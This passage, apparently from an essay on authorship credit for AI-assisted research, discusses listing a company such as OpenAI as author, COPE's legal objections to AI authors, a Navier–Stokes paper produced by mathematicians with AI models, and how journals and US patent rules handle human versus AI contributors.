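OpenAI has used a variation on this, listing the company as the author. A company can sign a copyright agreement and be sued, so it meets COPE's legal objections to AI authors better than a model does. But readers can't learn from a company's name which of its mathematicians helped, or how much they did. The European Mathematical Society noted that OpenAI was the listed author of the Navier–Stokes paper although, according to the paper, mathematicians and AI models had produced the result together.

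For a single paper, a journal could list people as authors, describe the agent's part in a contribution statement, and put the technical details in the methods section. US patent applicants have less freedom because they must name only natural persons as inventors, even if they filed the same invention abroad with an AI as a joint inventor.
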